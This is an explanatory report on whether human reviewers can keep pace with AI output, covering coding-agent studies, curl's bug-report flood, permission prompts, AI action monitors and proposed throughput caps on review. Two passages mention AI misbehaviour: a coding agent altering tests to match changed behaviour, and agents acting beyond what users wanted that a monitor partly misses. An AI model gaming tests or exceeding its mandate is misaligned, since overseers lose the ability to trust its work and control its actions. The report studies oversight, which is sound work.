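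Reid and colleagues say one reason AI agents work better in software than in law is that programs can verify much of the output and errors show up quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess a legal argument. A court clerk can use a database to catch an invented case, but no software can show whether a judge was right to disbelieve an asylum seeker. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change within minutes, which is rarely possible with a deportation.

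Tests work best when the right answer is already known, for example when a programmer rewrites old code that should behave exactly as before. They are less useful for new features because they cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write down. Osmani also warns that an agent may change how a program behaves and then alter the test to match, so reviewers should read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

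#### When the tests pass and the code is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when the supplied checks miss an error. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

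Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking how sure they felt would not have exposed the bad code.

Most had tried to check the agent's work:

| What happened | Unfixed defects |
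| --- | --- |
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the balance did not come to zero, but the hard part was thinking of that test.

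Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. The improvement came mainly from better-targeted checks.

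A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the second sequence, so this is weak evidence. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The 39% average is therefore a poor guide to how many defects professionals miss at work.

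### curl and the cost of bug reports

Software projects also have to review bug reports about code they have already released. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, runs on billions of devices, and a small team handles its security reports. In 2019 the project began offering a reward, or *bug bounty*, to anyone who reported a real vulnerability, and it eventually paid over $100,000 for 87 of them.

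AI made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated nonsense. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Several team members looked at each report, often for half an hour or more. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends 20 hours for each real vulnerability at a 15% success rate and 60 hours at 5%.

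curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send in guesses. By then, AI had already shown that it could also find real faults. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems that he had found with AI tools, and it led to about 50 fixes. In spring 2026 Stenberg reported that the nonsense had largely stopped and that good AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than ever. The end of the rewards may have helped, but AI models were improving at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two.

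Good reports also made work for the team. The team can close a false report once it has found the mistake, but for a correct one it has to reproduce the fault, write and test a fix, release a new version and warn users. Naito expected better AI to leave this part of the work unchanged.

Suppose rejecting a report takes three hours and dealing with a real vulnerability takes 20. A hundred reports would take 385 hours if five were real and 1,150 hours if 50 were. The team would be three times as busy, though it would also fix ten times as many vulnerabilities, which attackers with the same AI tools might otherwise find first. Reporters can reduce the work by including a tested fix, but a maintainer still has to review it.

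#### Limits on who may contribute

Some projects have responded by restricting contributions. In January 2026 Ghostty, a terminal program, began accepting AI-assisted pull requests only for problems its maintainers had already agreed to fix. The drawing tool tldraw started automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. In February GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators.

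These rules mostly depend on who the contributor is or whether anyone asked for the work, whereas arXiv and some conferences cap the number of papers per author. The rules save maintainers a lot of reading by letting them turn down a change without opening it. But newcomers have traditionally joined projects by sending in unrequested fixes, and some of them go on to become maintainers. A strict rule could therefore reduce review capacity in the long run.

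Osmani prefers to ask for evidence. Contributors would have to explain the purpose of a change, keep it reasonably small and show that they had run the code. This keeps projects open to strangers and moves some of the checking to the person who created the work. AI can also write the explanation, so proof that the code ran is probably more useful.

### Requests for permission

A coding agent can delete files, install software and change a live website, so developers commonly make it ask the user for approval before a risky action. The user then becomes a reviewer who may face dozens of small decisions an hour.

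*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that to decide well whether to approve an agent's action, the user has to understand the action, remember what the agent has already done, and foresee how this step fits into its plan. Early evidence suggests that people mostly make quick, routine judgments instead.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Whether 93% was too high depends on how many of the approved actions were mistakes, which the figure does not show.

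People also turn off requests for approval more often as they gain experience. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which can be a sensible use of attention if they are actually watching.

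*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from modelling rather than a study of people, that asking users for approval more often can let more harm through. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and a filter asks the user about only the ten riskiest, which include 80% of the harmful ones. The user has time to read all ten requests and stops 90% of the harmful actions among them, or 72% of all harmful actions. If the filter instead asks about all 100, the tired user makes ten times as many decisions but stops only half of the harmful actions. Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar conclusion about overloaded reviewers, who reasonably check less.

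#### What developers replaced the prompts with

One replacement for approving each action is a *sandbox*, a closed-off area in which the agent can reach only certain files and websites. The user sets the boundaries once, and the agent asks only when it needs to cross them. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention, but it does not stop the agent from doing the wrong thing inside the boundaries.

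Another approach is to let a second AI model judge each action. Anthropic added this option to Claude Code in March 2026. In its tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. This is better than no check, but it may be worse than a careful person. Nobody has published the same test with tired users clicking through requests.

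Many organisations instead keep agents' unsupervised runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on agents in actual use, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### How much human review an agent needs

If people can check only some of an agent's work, it matters whether the agent can indicate which parts are doubtful. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on medical records rather than code. They gave 750 cases to 16 AI systems. In a typical case, the system had to judge whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. The researchers then set a confidence threshold for each system, accepted the answers above it and sent the rest to a human reviewer, whom they assumed to be right 90% of the time.

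GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Showing that the AI and reviewer together were at least 76% reliable required sending 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to a person, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

The difference came from how well the systems' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on a first set of cases, to leave a safety margin. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, people would have had to review nearly half of the cases to reach 81%. Both systems required less review than that, but Sonnet 5 more often reported low confidence when it was wrong. In the second set of cases, about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

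An office with 1,000 such cases a week would need people to review 392 with one system and 296 with the other, a difference that accuracy scores would not reveal. The exact gap depends on the target. Some systems used only a few confidence levels, which forced the researchers to choose a threshold that was too strict. People had to review 61.9% of cases with Qwen-3.7-Plus and only 33.9% with MiniMax-M3, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative.

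The assumption about the reviewer matters more. No human reviewer took part, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time however many cases arrived. They calculated that the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time. The one with GPT-5.4 sends more cases to people and would need them to be right 81% of the time, so it leaves less room for mistakes caused by fatigue.

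### Oversight saturation

The load grows again when one person supervises several agents. Reid and colleagues call it *oversight saturation* when agents produce decisions needing human attention faster than people can deal with them. If ten agents each ask a question every ten minutes, their supervisor gets one a minute. Answering properly may also require knowing what the other nine are doing, so each question can take longer to answer as the number of questions rises.

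Other agents in the team do not reliably correct an agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the crucial error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have caught many mistakes. Even so, the results suggest that a separate checker that looks specifically for conflicting evidence could help more than another agent working on the task.

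Some programmers avoid saturation by putting more effort in before the code is written. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would leave 12 minutes for each. Chen has largely stopped reading the code. He writes detailed plans before the agents start, relies on automated checks afterwards and steps in when an agent gets stuck. He works alone, so no colleagues need to understand the code. A team that maintains a payment system for millions of customers would take a much larger risk by working this way.

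## Limiting throughput to protect review

Chen kept up with his agents by giving up reading most of their code. An organisation that wants people to go on reading can instead limit how much reaches them. Throughput limits differ mainly in what they restrict:

| What the limit restricts | Example | What it protects | How people get around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions per person | arXiv's two papers a month | Reviewers, from a few very prolific people | Recruit co-authors, or put more into each submission |
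| Load admitted to review | The blocked 2026 rule on immigration appeals | The total time reviewers spend | Go to another court or journal |
| Decisions per reviewer | 100 smear slides a day | A minimum average time per item | Reviewers take a second job or work too fast within the limit |
| Speed, through fees or waiting periods | Fees for extra patent claims | Reviewers, from cheap bulk submissions | Pay, or hire people to wait |

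A fee or a limit per person doesn't cap the total number of submissions, because more people can always pay or submit. Capping the amount of work admitted for review, or the number of decisions each reviewer makes, does limit the workload, but the excess usually ends up in a backlog.

Flow-by-Flow, which Naito proposes for patent offices, courts and journals, combines a limit per person, a cap on reviewers' hours and a time penalty for anything beyond the ordinary. The argument for it is based on how fast the work grows.

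### Why hiring may not keep up

Suppose the load (V × L) starts at W₀ hours and grows by a fraction g every year. Capacity starts at C₀ hours, and hiring adds the same number of hours each year, a fraction a of the starting level. After t years the load is W₀(1 + g)^t and capacity is C₀(1 + at). If s = C₀/W₀ is the office's initial slack, the two are equal when

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

The left side compounds and the right side rises in a straight line, so the load always wins in the end. Taking logarithms shows when:

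t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

Hiring changes s and a, which appear only inside logarithms, so even large increases delay the crossing only slightly. With no further hiring, doubling capacity delays it by ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% annual growth, that is 0.693/0.262, or 2.6 years, for an office of any size.

The two-reviewer office would have 160 items to review each week now, 208 in a year, 270 in two years and 352 in three. Four reviewers can handle 320, so they would fall behind during the third year. Eight reviewers would keep up for another 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay the backlog by only 11.4 years.

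Slowing the growth in work preserves review capacity for longer than hiring does. An office that now uses half of its capacity runs out after 2.6 years if its work grows 30% a year. Hiring a tenth of its original staff every year would extend that to 3.9 years, and slowing growth to 15% would extend it to five.

The algebra is sound, but it is much less certain that load compounds for long. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who started using AI raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on the field. That is a one-time jump per author, so growth could level off once most authors use AI. Mathematics submissions to arXiv rose 33.5% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but American patent filings fell in 2025.

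Review capacity could also compound, in which case the work to be checked would overwhelm reviewers only if it grew faster. Naito assumes that AI tools for reviewers can increase that capacity only up to a limit, which seems too pessimistic if the tools improve every year, as drafting tools have.

### How Flow-by-Flow works

The office only counts submissions and tracks hours. It does not judge quality, because human screeners would use up the time that the cap should save, and AI screeners could make the same kinds of error that reviewers are there to catch.

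#### The load score

For a patent application, the office counts the claims, pages and cited references, and divides each count by the median for earlier applications in the same field. If the resulting ratios are x₁, x₂ and x₃, then

score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

The weights w reflect how much each feature lengthens review. If every weight is 1, an ordinary application scores 1, and one with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 8. The ratios multiply because an examiner may have to compare each claim with each reference.

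The max(1, x) terms stop a low count from cancelling out a high one. For example, an application with ten times the usual claims but a fifth of the usual pages and references scores 10. Multiplying the ratios without these terms would give 0.4, which is below the ordinary application's score of 1.

The medians come from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI, because otherwise everyone's submissions could grow longer without raising anyone's score. An office can estimate the weights from its own records of review time. Research on over 200,000 European patent applications found that extra claims lengthen examination, but nobody has tested a combined score against real review times.

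People will also learn to game the score. A chatbot can condense a long description into fifteen dense pages that take just as long to check. Basing the score on several features makes this harder, since cutting one tends to push material into another, but Naito expects the score to lose its value eventually.

#### The cap and the costly route

The cap limits the total hours reviewers spend on review, for example to 100 a week. An item counts as finished only after a check at the required depth, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. Without the depth requirement, a manager could still ask for three times as many decisions in the same 100 hours.

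Submissions go straight into the queue if the office has verified the submitter's identity, the submitter is within a personal allowance and the score is below a threshold. Anything else has to take a costlier route into the same queue. Naito sets four requirements for that route:

- It must not judge content.
- It must not use reviewers' time.
- Submitters must pay with an identified person's time rather than with money.
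- Each submission must carry its own cost, so that nobody can clear a whole batch at once.

Waiting in person is one arrangement that meets all four. The submitter shows identification at an office, waits, shows it again and receives a passcode for one submission. The wait is a base time, perhaps two hours, multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. A submission at eight times the threshold would take 16 hours, which the submitter could spread over several sessions.

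Naito offers this as proof that the requirements are compatible and does not recommend it as it stands. It would be hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office. It would also do little to deter valuable submissions. If a company can pay people $30 an hour to wait, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a filing that is worth $10,000 to the company and scores twice the threshold. Mass filings worth a few dollars each are much easier to deter.

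The ban on paying with money is hard to defend once companies can hire people to wait. Two hours of waiting at $30 an hour costs a company about as much as a $60 fee, but the fee could fund more review, while the waiting produces nothing. Naito replies that a fee high enough to restrain a rich submitter would exclude many others, and that waiting at least limits a company's submissions by the number of people it can recruit. A fee that rises steeply with each person's submissions would probably achieve much of this with less waste, if the office checks identities.

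### What the cap guarantees

Under these rules, reviewers never work more than the capped hours. If the score badly underestimates the work a submission needs, they finish fewer items that week.

The cap doesn't limit the backlog. From one week to the next,

new backlog = old backlog + hours of work admitted − capped hours

with zero as the minimum. If the admitted work averages more than the cap, the backlog and the waiting time grow without end. To prevent that, the office has to admit less, by raising the cost of the extra route, tightening allowances or drawing lots.

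If demand keeps compounding, an office with fixed review capacity has to admit a shrinking share of it. An office that is exactly full today and faces 30% annual growth could admit only 27% of the demand after five years. Limiting intake would at least make the overload visible, because people can see and dispute a published queue or a lottery but can't easily tell when reviewers have started skimming.

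### The simulated gain of three years

Naito compared the design with better supervision alone (more staff, training and tools) in a simulation with 100,000 random sets of assumptions. In each, the number of submissions grows by 10% to 27% a year and the work per submission by 10% to 40%. The limit per person lets volume at most double. The score initially cuts the load by 50% to 95%, but this effect fades over 5 to 50 years as people learn to evade the score.

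The median office exceeds its capacity in year five with better supervision alone and in year eight with the full design. The median gain is three years, and the middle half of the results run from one to four. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Full design lasts longer | Better supervision alone lasts longer | Median gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main ranges | 91.2% of runs | 1.8% | 3 years |
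| Score cuts the load by half at first and stops working after five years | 19.9% | 31.4% | none |
| Limit per person but no score | 16.1% | 54.9% | one year lost |
| Score but no limit per person | 76.0% | 6.5% | 1 year |
| Volume grows by only 0% to 5% a year | 48.6% | 33.4% | none |
| Work per submission doesn't grow | 94.5% | 0% | at least 16 years |

The limit per person does badly by itself because Naito assumes that running the full design takes money away from hiring. Without that assumption, which works against the proposal, the median gain would be five years. A limit that costs nothing to run always does at least as well as improved supervision alone.

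If the score's effect fades within about six years, the full design performs best in fewer than half of the runs, however strong the effect was at first. Naito thinks applicants might learn to evade the score within one or two years. It therefore makes sense to start with the limit per person and the cap, add the score only if submissions become denser, and drop it when it stops working.

Growth in work per submission matters almost as much as the score, and nobody has measured how AI affects it. Social Security files grew from 166 pages to 940 in 12 years, or about 15% a year, so growth within the assumed range is possible, though page counts are only a rough guide to hours of review.

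Every simulated office also starts with at least half of its capacity free. Immigration courts, with about 3.5 million pending cases, have long had less spare capacity than that, so a cap there would mean rationing from the first day. Even with that much capacity free at the start, the median office can handle only half of the demand by year ten under the full design, and 18% with better supervision alone.

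### How an office could set a cap

Naito suggests plotting reviewers' errors against their workload for each type of task, then setting the cap safely below the point where errors start to rise. Deliberately varying the workload and planting errors would provide better data for this than ordinary records, because offices don't see most of the errors their reviewers miss, and busy weeks may bring different kinds of cases.

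The two-reviewer office could vary its weekly load among 120, 160, 200 and 240 items, in random order, for several months. Each week someone would slip in about five drafts with known errors. These would take two and a half hours to check at the normal pace and would raise the share of faulty drafts only from 10% to about 13%. Returning to the normal pace now and then, which the cervical smear studies did not do, would show whether accuracy recovers.

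With the error curve assumed for this office, the expected results are:

| Items per week | Minutes per item | Share of errors caught | Caught out of 50 planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 40 | 84% | 42 |
| 160 | 30 | 78% | 39 |
| 200 | 24 | 72% | 36 |
| 240 | 20 | 66% | 33 |
| 320 | 15 | 57% | 28 |
| 480 | 10 | 44% | 22 |

On this curve, each extra item lowers accuracy a little, even at low volumes, so somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable. If the office wants to catch three quarters of errors, its limit is just under 180 items a week. A real curve may bend more sharply, for example where reviewers stop opening attachments, which would make the limit easier to choose.

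A test with fifty planted errors measures the share that reviewers catch to within about 12 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 78% from one of 44%, but not from one of 72%. Detecting the smaller difference reliably would take about 800 planted errors at each pace, and checking them all would occupy both reviewers for nine weeks. A small office can't pool results from hundreds of people as a large agency can, so it has to choose a cautious pace and keep testing.

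The cap also needs to leave reviewers some spare time, because items arrive irregularly and the queue would never stabilize if reviewers were always busy. At 144 items a week, full checks take 72 of the office's 80 hours. The other eight hours would cover the test drafts and about three hours of repairs, if each escaped error takes an hour to fix.

### The cap compared with the alternatives

Now suppose that 480 drafts arrive every week and 48 of them contain an error. To keep the comparison simple, the cap uses all 80 hours and repairs take no time. With risk sorting, a signal puts 70% of the faulty drafts into the riskiest third. With AI pre-screening, the AI finds half of the faulty drafts, and submitters correct them before a reviewer sees them. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

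| Response | Reviewer hours | Items decided | Escaped errors | Escaped errors per 100 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-minute check of everything | 80 | 480 | 27 | 5.6 |
| Cap, with full checks for 160 items | 80 | 160 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Four more reviewers | 240 | 480 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Full checks for the riskiest third, the rest approved unread | 80 | 480 | 22 | 4.6 |
| AI pre-screening, then ten-minute checks | 80 | 480 | 13.5 | 2.8 |
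| AI pre-screening, then full checks for the riskiest third | 80 | 480 | 11 | 2.3 |

The cap lets through the fewest errors, mainly because the office makes a third as many decisions. Those decisions are exactly as accurate as the six-person office's. The choice between the two is whether to pay for 160 more hours a week or leave 320 people without an answer. About 288 of those people's drafts have no errors.

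Hiring prevents about 16 more errors a week than ten-minute checks do, and each of those errors takes ten hours of work to prevent. That is probably worthwhile for asylum decisions but not for typing mistakes in expense claims.

Sorting by risk works better than giving every draft ten minutes only if the risk signal puts more than 56% of the faulty drafts into the riskiest third. AI pre-screening looks better in this example. An AI that found 61% of the faulty drafts would match the effect of adding four reviewers, provided that the reviewers stayed as alert as before.

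Reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining errors once faulty drafts are half as common, because people tend to miss more of what is rare. They may also assume that the AI has already found everything. If they stopped catching anything, 24 errors would escape, only slightly fewer than with short checks and no AI. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of the sound drafts and each dispute takes 15 minutes, the reviewers lose more than five hours a week to false alarms. The last row of the table is also optimistic, because an AI that overlooks an error will probably rate that draft as low-risk.

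On these assumptions, a permanent cap gives up a lot of output for the accuracy it gains. It makes more sense for an office to set the cap at its measured capacity and raise it as it hires people or proves that its AI screening works. Without a cap, managers can meet rising volume by cutting the time spent on each item, long before the office has more staff or proven screening.

### Objections and replies

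#### Delay harms people

By delaying decisions, a cap can do more harm to someone waiting for disability benefits than a hurried review would. Naito replies that overload already harms people, because a person who gets only nominal review has in effect not had their case examined. To reduce the harm from delay, the design treats the day of submission as the filing date, lets urgent types of case skip the queue, and allows staff who don't review cases to grant hardship waivers.

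Caps suit papers, patents and proposed code much better than benefits or asylum, because a protected filing date is worth a lot to an inventor but doesn't help a sick person pay rent. Where waiting is harmful, extra reviewers or provisional payments are usually better. Naito would adopt the design only if the yearly harm of nominal review, multiplied by the years of proper review gained, exceeds the total burden on submitters and the institution. He does not claim that any field meets this test.

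#### Caps ration access

Liu and Tan object that author quotas favour established researchers over newcomers with breakthrough ideas. A quota based on track record would do that, but an equal limit for everyone mostly restricts the people who submit the most, and they tend to be established.

An overloaded office has to ration review somehow, and without a limit on submissions it does so by delaying work or reading it shallowly. Reviewers who have no time to read may also rely on the submitter's reputation, which is no fairer to newcomers than a limit would be.

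Courts have less freedom to limit filings because access to them is a right. They can limit the length of documents and restrict people who keep filing hopeless cases, but a monthly quota of lawsuits would be much harder to justify. They also cannot simply let a backlog grow, since people have a right under human rights law to a hearing within a reasonable time. An international trade agreement similarly forbids unwarranted delay in granting patents.

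#### Rivals without caps will win

If one journal limits submissions, authors can send their papers to another. Naito accepts this and leaves coordination between institutions outside the proposal. He expects journals and private platforms to adopt limits first because they don't need new laws. A journal may not mind losing weak papers to its rivals, but an office that depends on fees will probably mind losing submissions. Publishing the results of planted-error tests would help careful institutions, since outsiders otherwise see only that they are slow.

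AI developers face the same problem with their own products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and "for third party evaluators to confirm this". Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, without waiting for its rivals. But under Amodei's plan, limiting the rate of progress would require industry-wide coordination and government support.

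In November 2026 the company went further and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. The stated aim is to slow AI's improvement of itself rather than to give evaluators time, so the wait isn't really a limit that protects review.

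#### AI may make fewer mistakes than the reviewers

Naito answers that high-stakes fields should be judged by their total number of serious failures, which can rise even while accuracy improves. That is true, but Naito leaves out the benefits of the extra decisions.

In the two-reviewer office, 2.2% of drafts still contain an error after a full check. If an AI wrote drafts with an error rate of 2%, approving them unread would be slightly more accurate than the old system. The office would then get more from checking a sample to confirm the rate than from skimming everything. As a rule of thumb, if careful checks of 150 random drafts find no errors, the true rate is probably below 2%. The checks would have to be very thorough, because reviewers who miss a fifth of errors would underestimate the AI's error rate.

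#### AI can check AI

Naito argues that somebody has to verify the AI checker too, so the work returns to the people who are accountable. But the same argument would apply to human reviewers, and nobody re-examines every decision they make. An office can test both kinds of checker with planted errors. The more practical worries are that the AI checker shares the drafting model's blind spots and that submitters learn to get past it.

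Liu and Tan point out that an AI reviewer can do things that human reviewers rarely have time for, such as running a paper's code or recalculating its statistics. In their model, requiring better AI review alongside AI writing tools keeps the average quality of accepted papers at 0.422, compared with 0.447 before AI and 0.346 on the current path.

But that scenario also sets the cost of submitting a paper at 0.14 instead of 0.08. Part of the recovery therefore comes from the higher submission cost, which a fee could also impose. The model supports combining AI review with some restraint on volume more than it supports relying on AI review alone.

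### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include some systems for deciding on public benefits. As Naito summarises Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to monitor how it works and to detect and deal with anomalies. He notes that such oversight rules specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with growing volume.

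Overload could still matter indirectly. A reviewer with a second or two per case cannot detect much, so a regulator could argue that the organisation has failed to provide real oversight. But Article 14 concerns the oversight of an AI system in use, so it would not obviously help a court or journal that receives documents other people wrote with a chatbot.

The duty does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those inside other products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines that translate the law into daily procedures. Work on the standards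 continues, and they would be a natural place to require organisations to test how many errors their reviewers catch at a normal workload.
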